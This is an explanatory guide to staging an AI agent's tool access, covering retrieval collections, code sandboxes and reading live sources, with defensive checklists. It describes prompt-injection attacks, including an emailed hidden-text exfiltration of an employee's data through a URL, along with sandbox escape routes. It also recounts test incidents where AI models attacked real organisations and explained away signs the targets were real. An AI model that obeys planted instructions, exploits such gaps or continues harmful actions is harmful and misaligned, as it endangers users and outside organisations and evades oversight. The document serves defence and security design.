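The Claude figures come from Anthropic's two system cards, and the DeepSeek figures from DeepSeek's model card, as quoted in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model with the lowest score without tools gained the most from using them, and the model with the highest score gained the least. Stronger models may already know more of what weaker ones have to look up. But the comparison covers only four models, and DeepSeek's card doesn't specify which tools its model had.

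Small differences in the table mean little. The ArXivMath gain is five more correct answers in 196 attempts. Anthropic's later card also gives Opus 5 different scores on Humanity's Last Exam, 56.6% and 63.6%, which would reduce its gain from 8.4 points to 7.0.

The comparison also doesn't show which tool helped. For the "with tools" runs on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic gave its models web search, a tool for fetching web pages, and code execution, which together belong at stage 3. The exam's questions are designed to be hard to answer with a quick internet search, so the results probably understate how much search helps with everyday work. For example, a model can easily answer a customer's question about a parcel, but only if it has the right lookup.

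Reporting only the score with tools is even less informative. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 beats Opus 4.8 by 7.1 points with tools and by 11.1 points without them, so the improvement lies in the model itself rather than in better use of tools.

### Why some answers need a tool

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) argue mathematically that tools let models reach some solutions that they can't reach in practice with text alone. One part of the argument is about chance and the other is about length.

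Suppose that solving a problem requires the output of a function that returns m binary digits, which look random but are always the same for the same input. A model with a tool for this function calls it and copies the result, while a model without the tool has to guess and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the first model writes a given solution with probability p, the second writes it with probability p × 2⁻ᵐ. When m is 256, 2⁻ᵐ is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so any sensible threshold for "reachable" will include the solution for the first model and exclude it for the second.

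Lin and Xu add that the model with the tool loses nothing, because it can always ignore the tool. This shows only that no text solution becomes impossible. Having the tool may make the model try plain text less often, so a solution just above the threshold could drop below it.

The part about length is more useful in practice. It goes as follows:

1. Fix a budget of B tokens, which covers the prompt, the model's writing and everything that passes to and from the tool.
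2. Take a method whose written-out steps grow with the size of the problem, such as checking every number from 1 to n.
3. As a program, the method takes a few dozen tokens for any n, because a loop does the repeating.
4. Written out in words, it takes at least one token per number, so at least n tokens.
5. Choose an n larger than B. The program still fits the budget and the written version doesn't.

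For ten million numbers, the written version would need at least ten million tokens, ten times the cap Anthropic set for each question in Humanity's Last Exam.

The argument assumes that the tool always returns the same output for the same input, that both sides use the same underlying model, and that the problem is large enough. It also requires the data to stay out of the prompt. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations that a single line of Python can solve. The system has a million coefficients, and pasting them into the prompt would use up the budget, so the tool must be able to read them from a file or compute them from a rule.

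The argument is also limited because it compares methods, whereas a user wants an answer. A model without tools can't add the numbers from 1 to ten million one at a time, but it can find the sum in one line with the formula n(n+1)/2. The olympiad result shows how much a model can do by finding a shorter method. Even so, in Lin and Xu's experiments on competition mathematics, the model with Python did better than the one without, including on problems that depend more on insight than on calculation. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 was better at reading charts and reconstructing technical designs when it had tools, at the same or lower cost.

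The two parts suggest different tools for the shop. The agent has to look up a delivery date because, like the scrambled string, it can't be worked out by reasoning. This extends Lin and Xu's proof, since they discuss search only informally. Totalling 40,000 returns is a problem of length, so the agent needs to run code in a sandbox. Neither job needs a tool that changes anything in the outside world.

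### How retrieval works

The smallest step up from stage 0 is to let the agent search documents that the operator has chosen. The usual method has six steps:

1. A program splits the documents into passages, often a few paragraphs each.
2. It builds an index of the passages. A keyword index records which words occur where. An embedding index stores a list of numbers for each passage, calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
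3. A user asks a question, and the model or the harness turns it into a search query.
4. The search program compares the query with the index and selects the few passages that match best, from those the user may read.
5. The harness places these passages in the model's context, preferably with their titles and dates.
6. The model writes an answer and names the passages it used.

Suppose a customer asks whether she can return opened headphones, and the shop's policy only mentions "audio equipment". A keyword search for "headphones" would miss the passage, while an embedding search would probably find it. If the search misses, the model may answer from its training data and give a return period that many shops use but this one doesn't. That answer will look the same as one based on the policy, so the last step should include the source.

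In retrieval, the harness adds passages from the collection to the model's prompt without retraining the model. This is one case of constructing the prompt, which *Agentic Large Language Models* lists among the harness's jobs. The model processes the added text much like anything else in its context, so the quality of the answer depends heavily on which documents are in the collection and which passages are retrieved.

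### What makes a collection fixed

NIST classifies retrieval as read-only access in a trusted environment in its grid of permissions and environments. Whether a particular collection fits that classification depends on who can add to it and where the queries go.

A fixed collection can change, but only when a named person approves the change. The shop might publish a new version of its help pages every month, after someone has read the edits. A folder that copies in every customer email overnight isn't fixed, because any stranger can add a document by writing to the shop. For access purposes, that folder counts as a live source and belongs at stage 3. A staff wiki that all 300 employees can edit could qualify as fixed if an editor approves pages before they enter the index, but not if the index copies every edit automatically.

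The other condition is that no query leaves the trusted system. A query such as "refund for a pregnancy test, order 5512" contains private information. If an outside company calculates the embeddings, it receives the query, so the shop must treat that company as part of its trusted system or calculate them itself.

Fetching a web page fails this condition because the address itself can send information to whoever runs the site. Anthropic found in its own tests that when a fetch tool accepted any address the model wrote, the model could run its own code on public web services, outside the sandbox, and make arbitrary web requests. Anthropic then restricted the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. A stage 1 search function should be more limited still, taking a query, searching one local index, and returning passages.

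### Planted and outdated documents

To mislead a model with a false document, an attacker has to get the document into the collection, make it rank highly for the right questions, and get the model to rely on it. Making it rank highly may be easier than it sounds. If a search returns five passages from a collection of 50,000, one planted passage that copies the wording of a common question can supply a fifth of what the model reads on the subject.

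Some planted text contains instructions to the model. This is prompt injection, which is a bigger danger on the open web. Other planted text states something false, such as a refund address that belongs to a fraudster. A filter for suspicious commands won't catch the false statement, because it reads like any other policy. At stage 1, it does damage only if someone reads the agent's answer and acts on it. Once the agent can also make payments, the same passage could lead it to pay the fraudster directly, so an operator should clean up the collection before adding such a tool.

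There are a few signs to look for in the search logs:

- One new document appears in the results for many unrelated questions.
- A passage repeats a likely question almost word for word.
- A passage addresses an AI system instead of a customer or employee.
- An answer relies on one document that contradicts several others.

None of these proves an attack, since a good FAQ page would trigger the first two. Someone can use them to choose which documents to read.

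Outdated documents are probably a more common problem than attacks. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the old and new policies will be nearly identical, and a search by meaning won't reliably rank the new one higher. The index is also a copy, so a file deleted from the shared drive can stay searchable until the index is rebuilt. Typical signs are two versions of one policy in the same results, or a citation that leads to a missing page. Telling the model to prefer recent documents helps if the dates are right, but removing the old version from the index is more dependable.

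An operator can measure the risk from false and outdated documents in a test copy of the collection. The operator writes 100 realistic questions, adds a false or outdated passage for each, and counts how often the search returns the bad passage and how often the answer repeats it. If the search often returns bad passages, the index needs fixing. If it returns few but the answers repeat most of those, the model relies too heavily on retrieved text, and clearer dates or a requirement to report contradictions may help.

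### Passages the user has no right to see

A retrieval system often runs under one account that can read the whole collection, even though its users have different access rights. If the shop indexes its personnel files along with its policies, a clerk who asks how sick pay works could get a colleague's medical note because it matches the question well. This can happen without an attack or a malfunction in any component.

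If the operator labels the note confidential and tells the model not to reveal it, the note is still in the context, and only the model's judgement protects it. The clerk could ask for a summary, or claim to be the personnel manager. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, an older and less capable model. An operator who relies on the model's judgement would therefore have to test it again with every upgrade.

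The search program should check the user's access rights before it returns anything. It should take the user's identity from the login session and never from an argument the model writes, because the model could enter someone else's name. It should also use current permissions, because an index that stores last month's permissions will keep serving files to an employee who has since changed departments.

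The program should also remove forbidden passages before it selects the best ones. If it selects the five best first and then removes the forbidden ones, a clerk may receive only one passage, or none, even though permitted ones exist further down the ranking. A message such as "four results hidden" would also reveal that relevant files exist. The same access rights have to apply to titles, previews and saved answers, because a saved summary of a confidential file is still confidential and could otherwise be shown to the next user who asks a similar question.

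### Checks before the agent gets another tool

The shop should confirm the following before it moves the agent beyond stage 1:

1. **Ownership.** Every document has a named owner, a source and a review date.
2. **Additions.** A tester tries to add a marked document by every ordinary route, including email, uploads and the wiki. None reaches the index without approval.
3. **Removals.** A tester replaces one policy and deletes another. The old text disappears from the search results within a set time.
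4. **Access rights.** Two test users with different rights ask the same questions, and the tester compares the passages the search returned as well as the answers. The tester then withdraws a right and repeats the questions.
5. **Queries.** Network logs show that no query or passage went outside the trusted system.
6. **Missing answers.** The agent gets questions that the collection can't answer, and says so instead of inventing a policy.

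The fourth check has to examine the retrieved passages because the answer may not reveal a faulty filter. If the model received the medical note, the test has failed even if the answer doesn't mention it. One forbidden passage is enough to stop the move, since the filter is ordinary software and should give the right result every time. The sixth check needs a tolerance because a model will sometimes invent a policy, and the shop has to decide how many invented policies it can accept.

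The shop also needs a reason to add the next tool. It can look for one by giving the agent a sample of real complaints at stage 1, recording which ones the agent can't resolve, and sorting those by what was missing. If most of the failures come from a badly written returns page, rewriting the page will help more than a new tool. If they come from sums over long lists, the agent needs to run code, and if they come from missing delivery dates, it needs a live lookup.

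## Running code in a sandbox

To total 40,000 returns, the shop's agent has to write and run a program. Running code is the most general tool an agent can have, because a program can do anything the account it runs under can do. On an employee's laptop, the tool that adds up refunds could also read the employee's email or upload a folder of contracts. At Stage 2, the code therefore runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach.

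### What a sandbox has to isolate

The shop's program needs to read a copy of the returns spreadsheet and write its results somewhere. It needs no other files, but a sandbox may not block access to them by default. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, but they can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords. An operator should turn on the setting that blocks reads outside the working folders.

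Some files inside the project folder need protection too. A coding agent loads some of its settings from there, so a program that edited them could give itself more access the next time the agent starts. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to these files. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also blocks writes to its own settings folder and to the folder that holds the project's version history.

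A program with an open network connection can send out anything it can read. Claude Code routes all network connections from sandboxed commands through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested address against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, and each addition weakens the boundary. Anthropic warns that a broad entry such as github.com can let data leak. The proxy also relies on the address the program gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, so code may be able to reach an unlisted host. A stage 2 agent needs no outside hosts, so its list can stay empty.

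Many programs need libraries from the internet. The cloud version of Codex can install them over the network during a setup phase, after which the agent works offline unless someone enables internet access.

The limits also have to cover every program that the first one starts. Both products do this, but programs already running outside the sandbox are harder to guard against. Docker, a common tool for managing containers, has a background service with wide control over the machine. If sandboxed code can send requests to that service, it can make the service do what the sandbox forbids, so Anthropic treats such access as access to the whole host. A debugger that accepts local connections without a password creates a similar gap.

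A working password or access token lets code act wherever that credential is valid. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so the operator must name each file and variable that holds one. It can also mask a credential, so the program sees a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value in requests to approved hosts. Masking prevents theft of the token but not its use, so a program with a masked token for the shop's payment service could still make payments. A stage 2 sandbox should contain no credentials that work outside it.

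Finally, a faulty loop can run all weekend, fill a disk or run up a cloud bill without crossing any of these boundaries, so the operator should cap running time, memory, processor use and disk space. Five minutes is more than enough for adding up returns. The time cap should apply to the whole session as well as to each program, since an agent can start a new program whenever the last one ends.

### Operating-system restrictions, containers and virtual machines

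The three main kinds of sandbox differ mostly in how much of the agent they enclose and whether they share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files and hardware.

| Method | What it protects | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The host's files and network, from the processes they cover | Shared kernel; may cover only some of the agent's tools | Low: built into macOS, two small packages on Linux |
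| Container | Files and programs outside the container, from everything run inside it | Shared kernel; folders connected to the container stay exposed | Medium: someone has to build and maintain the container |
| Virtual machine | The host, with a separate kernel in between | Connected folders and open network routes stay exposed | High, unless a provider hosts it |

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes virtual machines as providing the strongest separation. With the other two methods, a flaw in the host's kernel could let code escape the sandbox. A container is probably enough for the shop's own calculations, but a company that runs strangers' code has a better reason to pay for a virtual machine.

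A sandbox restricts only the parts of an agent that run inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but the tools that edit files and fetch web pages run outside it, as do local MCP servers. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* describes assuming that the sandbox restricts everything as the most common mistake. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, or using a separate program that applies the operating-system restrictions to all of it.

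Claude Code's web-fetch tool ignores the sandbox's list of allowed domains, so an agent that has it can read live websites even if its commands have no network access. That puts the agent at stage 3. Codex has a web search tool that by default returns results from a cache maintained by OpenAI. Strangers wrote the cached pages, and OpenAI advises treating them as untrusted, so an operator who wants a stage 2 agent should disable that tool as well.

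None of the three methods changes what the model receives. If the agent reads a spreadsheet, the contents still go to the company that runs the model. The shop should first remove customers' names and addresses from the copy, since they aren't needed to total returns.

### What goes in and what comes out

At stage 2 an agent may run code and tests, edit scratch files and analyse data copied in for it. It may not send anything over the network, use real credentials or write to shared storage. The ban on shared storage is easy to overlook, but if the output folder syncs to the office's shared drive, a bad file reaches colleagues within seconds. The agent has then changed something outside its sandbox without using the network itself. A folder that persists between jobs also lets a file planted in one job affect the next, so each job should start in a new sandbox.

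The results still have to get out. A simple procedure has four steps:

1. The agent writes its results to one output folder.
2. The harness stops every program in the sandbox and copies that folder out.
3. A person reviews the copy, checking a few totals by hand or reading a list of the changed lines of code.
4. The reviewer puts the accepted results where they belong, using their own account.

The third step is risky because the reviewer has more access than the agent. If the reviewer runs the agent's script to see whether it works, the script can access the reviewer's files and passwords. A spreadsheet with macros can cause the same problem. The reviewer should read code before running it and test it inside the sandbox. The shop should ask for totals as plain text.

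Some products automate the last step. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy for the web version of Claude Code that holds the real GitHub token outside the sandbox. The agent gets a limited credential, and the proxy runs checks, such as whether the agent is pushing only to the configured branch. The design is sensible, but the push changes a repository outside the sandbox, so the agent is at stage 4.

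### Permission to act and the reach of an action

Coding agents also have permission modes, which determine whether the agent has to ask before an action. People often mistake these for sandboxes, which determine what the action can reach once it runs. Anthropic's guide to permission modes makes this distinction for Claude Code. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before most edits, commands and network connections. Another mode blocks every action that would otherwise need a permission prompt, and a third skips nearly all prompts.

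Suppose a user approves a command that runs a project's tests because its text looks harmless, but one of the tests would delete the user's home folder. A sandbox blocks the deletion because it limits what the running program can do, regardless of the command's text. But it doesn't prevent damage inside the folder the agent is allowed to change. If the agent deletes every file in the project, the user needs a copy or a version history to get them back.

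Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Current versions also start terminal sessions in a mode where a second model, instead of the user, reviews actions. As a result, a new user may see no prompt for most actions and have no boundary enforced by the operating system. Codex turns its local sandbox on by default. Its three presets correspond to the following stages if web search is off and no other tools are connected.

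| Codex preset | Allowed without asking | What approval can add | Stage with prompts turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files | Edits, commands, network access | 1 for a fixed collection, otherwise 3 |
| Workspace-write | Read files; edit and run commands in the project's workspace, without network access | Edits elsewhere, network access | 2 for a scratch copy, 4 for the real project |
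| Full access | Anything the user's account can do, including network access | Nothing, since there is no boundary | 5 |

Turning prompts off makes the boundary firmer in the first two rows, because nobody can approve an exception, but with full access it removes the last check. An operator can therefore tell little about risk from a "never ask" setting without knowing which sandbox goes with it. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows only the read-only and workspace-write modes and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

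Permission settings can also weaken the sandbox. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may propose to run it again outside. If the user has already approved that kind of command, the second attempt runs without a prompt. In the mode that skips prompts, sandboxed commands can reach hosts that aren't on the allowed list, unless the operator has made the list strict. A stage 2 deployment should disable retries outside the sandbox and use a strict list.

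Settings can also fail without anyone noticing, leaving an agent to run without the strict boundary described in its configuration file. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for instance because a package is missing, the agent runs commands without it unless an operator has changed a setting to make it exit instead. Codex's newer permission profiles, still in beta, don't combine with its older sandbox settings. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, one old setting left in any loaded configuration file normally makes Codex ignore the default profile.

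### The open connections in Anthropic's tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but the connection was open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the test environments.

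| Model | Runs | What happened | What the model did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems ran | Repeatedly described the setting as a simulation and continued |
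| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

Nothing blocked the connection, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox. OpenAI had disclosed a different kind of failure in July, in which its models exploited an unknown flaw to leave a sealed test environment. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case involving Mythos 5, but the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

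Anthropic found the first three incidents, six runs in all, by searching 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. About one run in 23,500 was affected, so a reviewer who read 500 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 2% chance of seeing one. The first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions, so an operator can't rely on complaints to reveal a leak.

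In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the prompts had ruled out internet access and the models treated what they found as part of the exercise. In September, it concluded that the models were also at fault, citing recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real.

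The main evidence comes from Anthropic rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts and changing what they saw. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when there were clearer signs that the system was real, but it usually continued unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better. It had assumed that the real company was a permitted target, and it continued much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns. This is Anthropic's analysis of its own models, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate separately.

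Both explanations can be true, and both matter to someone setting up a sandbox. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Without that isolation, the models' own judgement was a poor substitute. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the rates on real systems could be quite different. Even so, 30% is far too high for an operator to rely on the model as a second safeguard.

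The false statement in the prompt probably made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore recommends writing boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a configuration error makes the claim false.

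The shop's agent is much less likely to attack anyone than the models in the tests, which were told to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic considers such attacks unlikely in ordinary use. But it also observes that agents often look for another way when they can't complete a task, and that may lead them to use an open connection. If the returns file is missing, the shop's agent might search the office network for a different copy, so the harness should check that the file is there before the job starts.

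A time limit of a few hours would also have helped. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so it would have ended all of them early, though perhaps not before the first intrusion.

### Testing the boundary before use

Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every security evaluation. The checklist below applies the same practice to an ordinary stage 2 sandbox. Each row pairs a test inside the sandbox with a check from outside, because either can mislead on its own.

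| What to test | Inside the sandbox | From outside |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Try to read a marked file outside the permitted folders, then try to change it | Confirm that the marked file is unchanged |
| Network | Try to contact a server the operator controls, by name and by numeric address | Confirm that the server received nothing |
| Processes | Start a second program that repeats the tests above, and try to reach services on the host | Confirm that no program is still running after the session ends |
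| Credentials | Search readable files and environment variables for passwords and tokens | Try anything found there, and revoke it if it works |
| Time and compute | Run an endless loop, then a program that keeps writing to disk | Confirm that the harness stopped both at the set limits |
| Other tools | Repeat the file and network tests with every other tool the agent has | Compare the tools in the session with the inventory |
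| Settings | Ask the harness to list the limits in force | Disable the sandbox on a test machine and confirm that the agent refuses to start |

The tester should first run the file and network tests outside the sandbox, where they should succeed. If the operator's server is down, a connection from inside will fail even if the sandbox doesn't block it. The tester also shouldn't treat the agent's account of its surroundings as evidence. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviewed the models' written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A record of network traffic doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

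In Claude Code, the agent has to run the test commands, because commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox. If the agent offers to repeat a failed command without the sandbox, the tester should refuse. Codex has a command that runs any chosen program in its sandbox, so a tester can do much of this testing without the model.

For high-risk work, Anthropic's guidance also has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model examines the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely, and it runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This is more than the shop needs for a spreadsheet, but reasonable for a company that runs strangers' code all day.

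Live monitoring covers what the tests missed. The monitor needs a list of the connections permitted for the job, and it should end the session and alert a person when it detects any other. At stage 2 the rule is simple enough for ordinary software to apply, since the only permitted connection is the harness's own link to the model.

The operator should repeat the tests after every change to the tools, the settings or the agent's software. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, for example, a project's settings could override a user's decision to forbid retries outside the sandbox. Opening another project could therefore remove a boundary the user had already tested.

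## Reading live outside sources

The shop's agent can total last month's returns in a sandbox with no network connection, but it has to read a live source to tell a customer where her parcel is today. At stage 3, an agent may search the web, read a mailbox or query the production database that the shop runs on. It may not send a message, submit a form or alter a record. Even moving an email to another folder counts as writing, so that isn't allowed either.

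Reading live outside sources can leak customers' data and let strangers influence the agent, though people tend to treat this stage as safe because the agent doesn't change anything.

### Enforcing read-only access

The most dependable limit is a credential that only allows reading. If the shop's delivery lookup runs under a read-only account and the agent tries to change an address, the database rejects the change, even if someone has misconfigured the harness. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends short-lived credentials that cover one resource and one kind of action, with a separate permission check at the resource. Many mail services offer similar read-only access to mailboxes.

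A person should choose the agent's credential. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automatic check stopped it.

A read replica is a copy of a live database that receives the original's changes but rejects direct writes. If an agent runs a badly written search on an online shop's replica, the search doesn't slow down the checkout, which uses the original. The copy may lag slightly, so an order from a few seconds ago can be missing. It holds the same private data as the original, so the agent's account on it needs the same narrow permissions.

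A tool's name or the first word of a query doesn't guarantee that the call only reads data. A function called get_invoice might create the invoice if none exists, and the query "SELECT cancel_order(5512)" cancels an order if a developer has defined cancel_order to do that. Waghmare and Sufi ran three simple SELECT queries on a disposable database and found its rows unchanged afterwards, but they don't extend that result to arbitrary SQL. The agent's account therefore needs limits on the functions it can run as well as the tables it can read.

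Tools can also change after someone has approved them. OpenAI warns in its guide that an update may add a write function to a read-only connector, and recommends blocking new functions until their owner has reviewed them. A read-only mode helps if operators turn it on. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, about 17% of users enable GitHub's.

The shop doesn't run the servers on the open web, so it can't issue a read-only account for them. It has to set limits on its own side, with a proxy that allows only listed destinations, a browser with no saved logins, and a block on submitting forms. A parcel lookup needs only the courier's tracking service. These limits matter even for plain page requests, because opening a link in an email can confirm a subscription or accept an invitation.

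### How reading does harm

Private data enters the model's context whenever the agent reads a customer's record. From there, it can appear in logs or in an answer to the wrong person. If the agent needs only a delivery date but the lookup returns the whole record, the customer's phone number and past complaints enter the context too. Approving the agent's outgoing messages doesn't help with this because, according to OpenAI's guide, approval doesn't undo the sensitive read or close other permitted routes for the data to leave.

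Hostile text can enter with the data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that this is hard to prevent because a model receives its user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably tell whose instructions matter. The agent might therefore follow an emailed instruction to forward password-reset messages, which anyone who knows the shop's email address can send.

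The third problem is that a request for information also sends information. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can use text that gets the agent to open a web address with private data, such as a customer's name, added at the end. The site's server records every address it receives, so the attacker can read the name in the log. The agent may open the address in the background, while loading an image or a link preview, and the user sees nothing.

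The Record reported on an attack of this kind against Deep Research, the research agent in ChatGPT. It began with an email titled "Restructuring Package – Action Items". The body contained instructions in white text, invisible to a person, for the agent to find the employee's full name and address in the inbox and open what looked like an employee lookup page. The page's URL pointed to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click anything, and the agent didn't need any write tools. The researchers who found the flaw considered such attacks nearly impossible for a business customer to detect. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

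A list of trusted sites offers only partial protection, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and an attacker can use a redirect to send the agent to his own server. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address. A separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records public addresses, and the agent may automatically open only those. An address that would leak data, such as one with a customer's name added at the end, is unlikely to be among them. If an address isn't on record, the agent must look elsewhere, or the user gets a warning and decides whether to open it. Searches can leak data in the same way, and OpenAI applies a similar check to those that Deep Research makes.

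This protects only against leaks through the address itself. A page that passes the check can still contain false statements or hostile instructions. The agent's choice of which public page to open may also reveal some information, though much less than an address, which can hold a whole paragraph.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Each of these problems is manageable on its own. An agent that reads hostile text but has no private data can't leak any, and an agent with private data is much safer if it reads only what the shop wrote. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content it reads, telling it to collect private data and send it to them. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves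 to avoid this combination entirely.

Checking tools one at a time cannot reveal this danger. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give the example of an email search tool, whose safety depends on what else the agent has. They also mention a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's computer. A user who installs three servers on different days may never notice that together they complete the trifecta.

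Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a design rule. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session. If it needs all three without starting a new session, it must not run autonomously, and someone or something reliable has to check its actions. The two rules differ in what they cover:

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
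|---|---|---|
| Input | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Effect | External communication | External communication or any change of state |
| Forbidden | All three together | All three in one session without supervision |

Meta's Rule of Two covers more kinds of harm than the trifecta. Suppose the shop's agent reads customer emails and order records and can edit orders, but can't contact anyone outside. The trifecta is incomplete because the data can't leave. The Rule of Two still rightly requires supervision, because a planted email could make the agent redirect a parcel. But Meta permits the full combination with human approval, and cautions that a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

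A stage 3 agent can have all three properties without any tools that write. The table applies them to four versions of the shop's agent.

| What the agent reads | Private data | Strangers' text | Route out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's help pages and delivery dates | Yes | No | No |
| The public web, with no shop data in the session | No | Yes | Yes |
| The customer-service mailbox | Yes | Yes | Only through links or images in its answers |
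| The mailbox and the public web | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mailbox agent avoids the full trifecta only if the harness displays its answers as plain text, because Willison counts loading an image and offering a link for the user to click among the ways data can leave. An agent that reads both email and web pages has the full trifecta, even though its tools might be called "read email" and "read page". An operator should therefore record the trifecta's three properties next to the agent's stage.

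The easiest remedy is often to split the work between two sessions. One looks up couriers' service notices on the web without access to customer data, and the other reads the mailbox without web access. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration within a session. For instance, it can browse first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. The connection has to stay off for the rest of the session, because the context still contains whatever the agent read online.

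A summary passed between two sessions can carry a planted instruction. The web session should therefore return fixed fields, such as a courier's name and the expected delay in days, and the harness should reject anything else. This is less flexible than a written summary, but a number between 0 and 30 leaves little room for an attack.

Neither rule makes an agent safe in general. Meta's rule doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, so a fake service notice could still make the shop promise the wrong delivery date. An agent with no private data can still bother other people, for example by filling in hundreds of forms on outside websites.

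### Trusted and untrusted sources

To apply either rule, an operator has to decide which sources are untrusted. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) classifies data-retrieval tools by who can influence the content. In an email client, the functions that fetch contacts and drafts are trusted because the client manages those data. The functions that read received emails and attachments are untrusted because outsiders write them. All four functions may connect to the same server, so an operator can't classify them by the server's reputation alone.

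The shop would have to apply this distinction field by field. The same database row can hold a delivery date from the shop's warehouse and a delivery note the customer typed at checkout. Untrusted text can also end up in the results of a trusted function, as when the function that fetches drafts returns one that quotes a customer's email. If a lookup returns a mixture, the operator should treat the whole result as untrusted or leave out the fields that outsiders can fill in.

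Sequeira and colleagues built Agent-Sentry, a defence that uses the distinction while an agent runs. It records where each value in a tool call came from and compares the call with earlier legitimate runs. It treats an address that the user supplied differently from one that appeared in an incoming email. On two public benchmarks, it blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of the legitimate runs.

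These results have little bearing on stage 3, because Agent-Sentry checks only tools that act. Sequeira and colleagues classify as retrieval any tool that reads outside data without modifying it, so a page request that leaks data through its URL would pass unchecked. They also exclude attacks that change only the agent's answer. An operator of a read-only agent needs a check on the requests the agent makes while reading.

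### A guard that remembers what the agent has read

Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a session guard that tracks whether the agent has read data in the current session. Once it has, any call that could send data out moves to the most restricted of their reversibility classes and needs approval, unless every destination is on an allowed list. The same page request may therefore go through at the start of a session but need approval later.

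Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and counted where each of several rules would have paused the agent. Other researchers had planted attacks in 949 of the runs, and the remaining 1,209 were benign. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those Waghmare and Sufi could link the success to a particular action.

| Rule for requiring approval | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approval points in 1,209 benign runs |
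|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Every write, no reads | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard paused all 29 attack actions, 11 more than a plain read/write rule, and added only nine approval points to the benign runs. All 11 extra cases depend on treating a web visit as a possible way for data to leave. If a web visit counts as an ordinary read, the guard pauses only 18 attack actions, as the last row of the table shows. The replay is therefore good evidence that a read/write rule misses attacks through web requests, but it doesn't show that the guard would catch other kinds.

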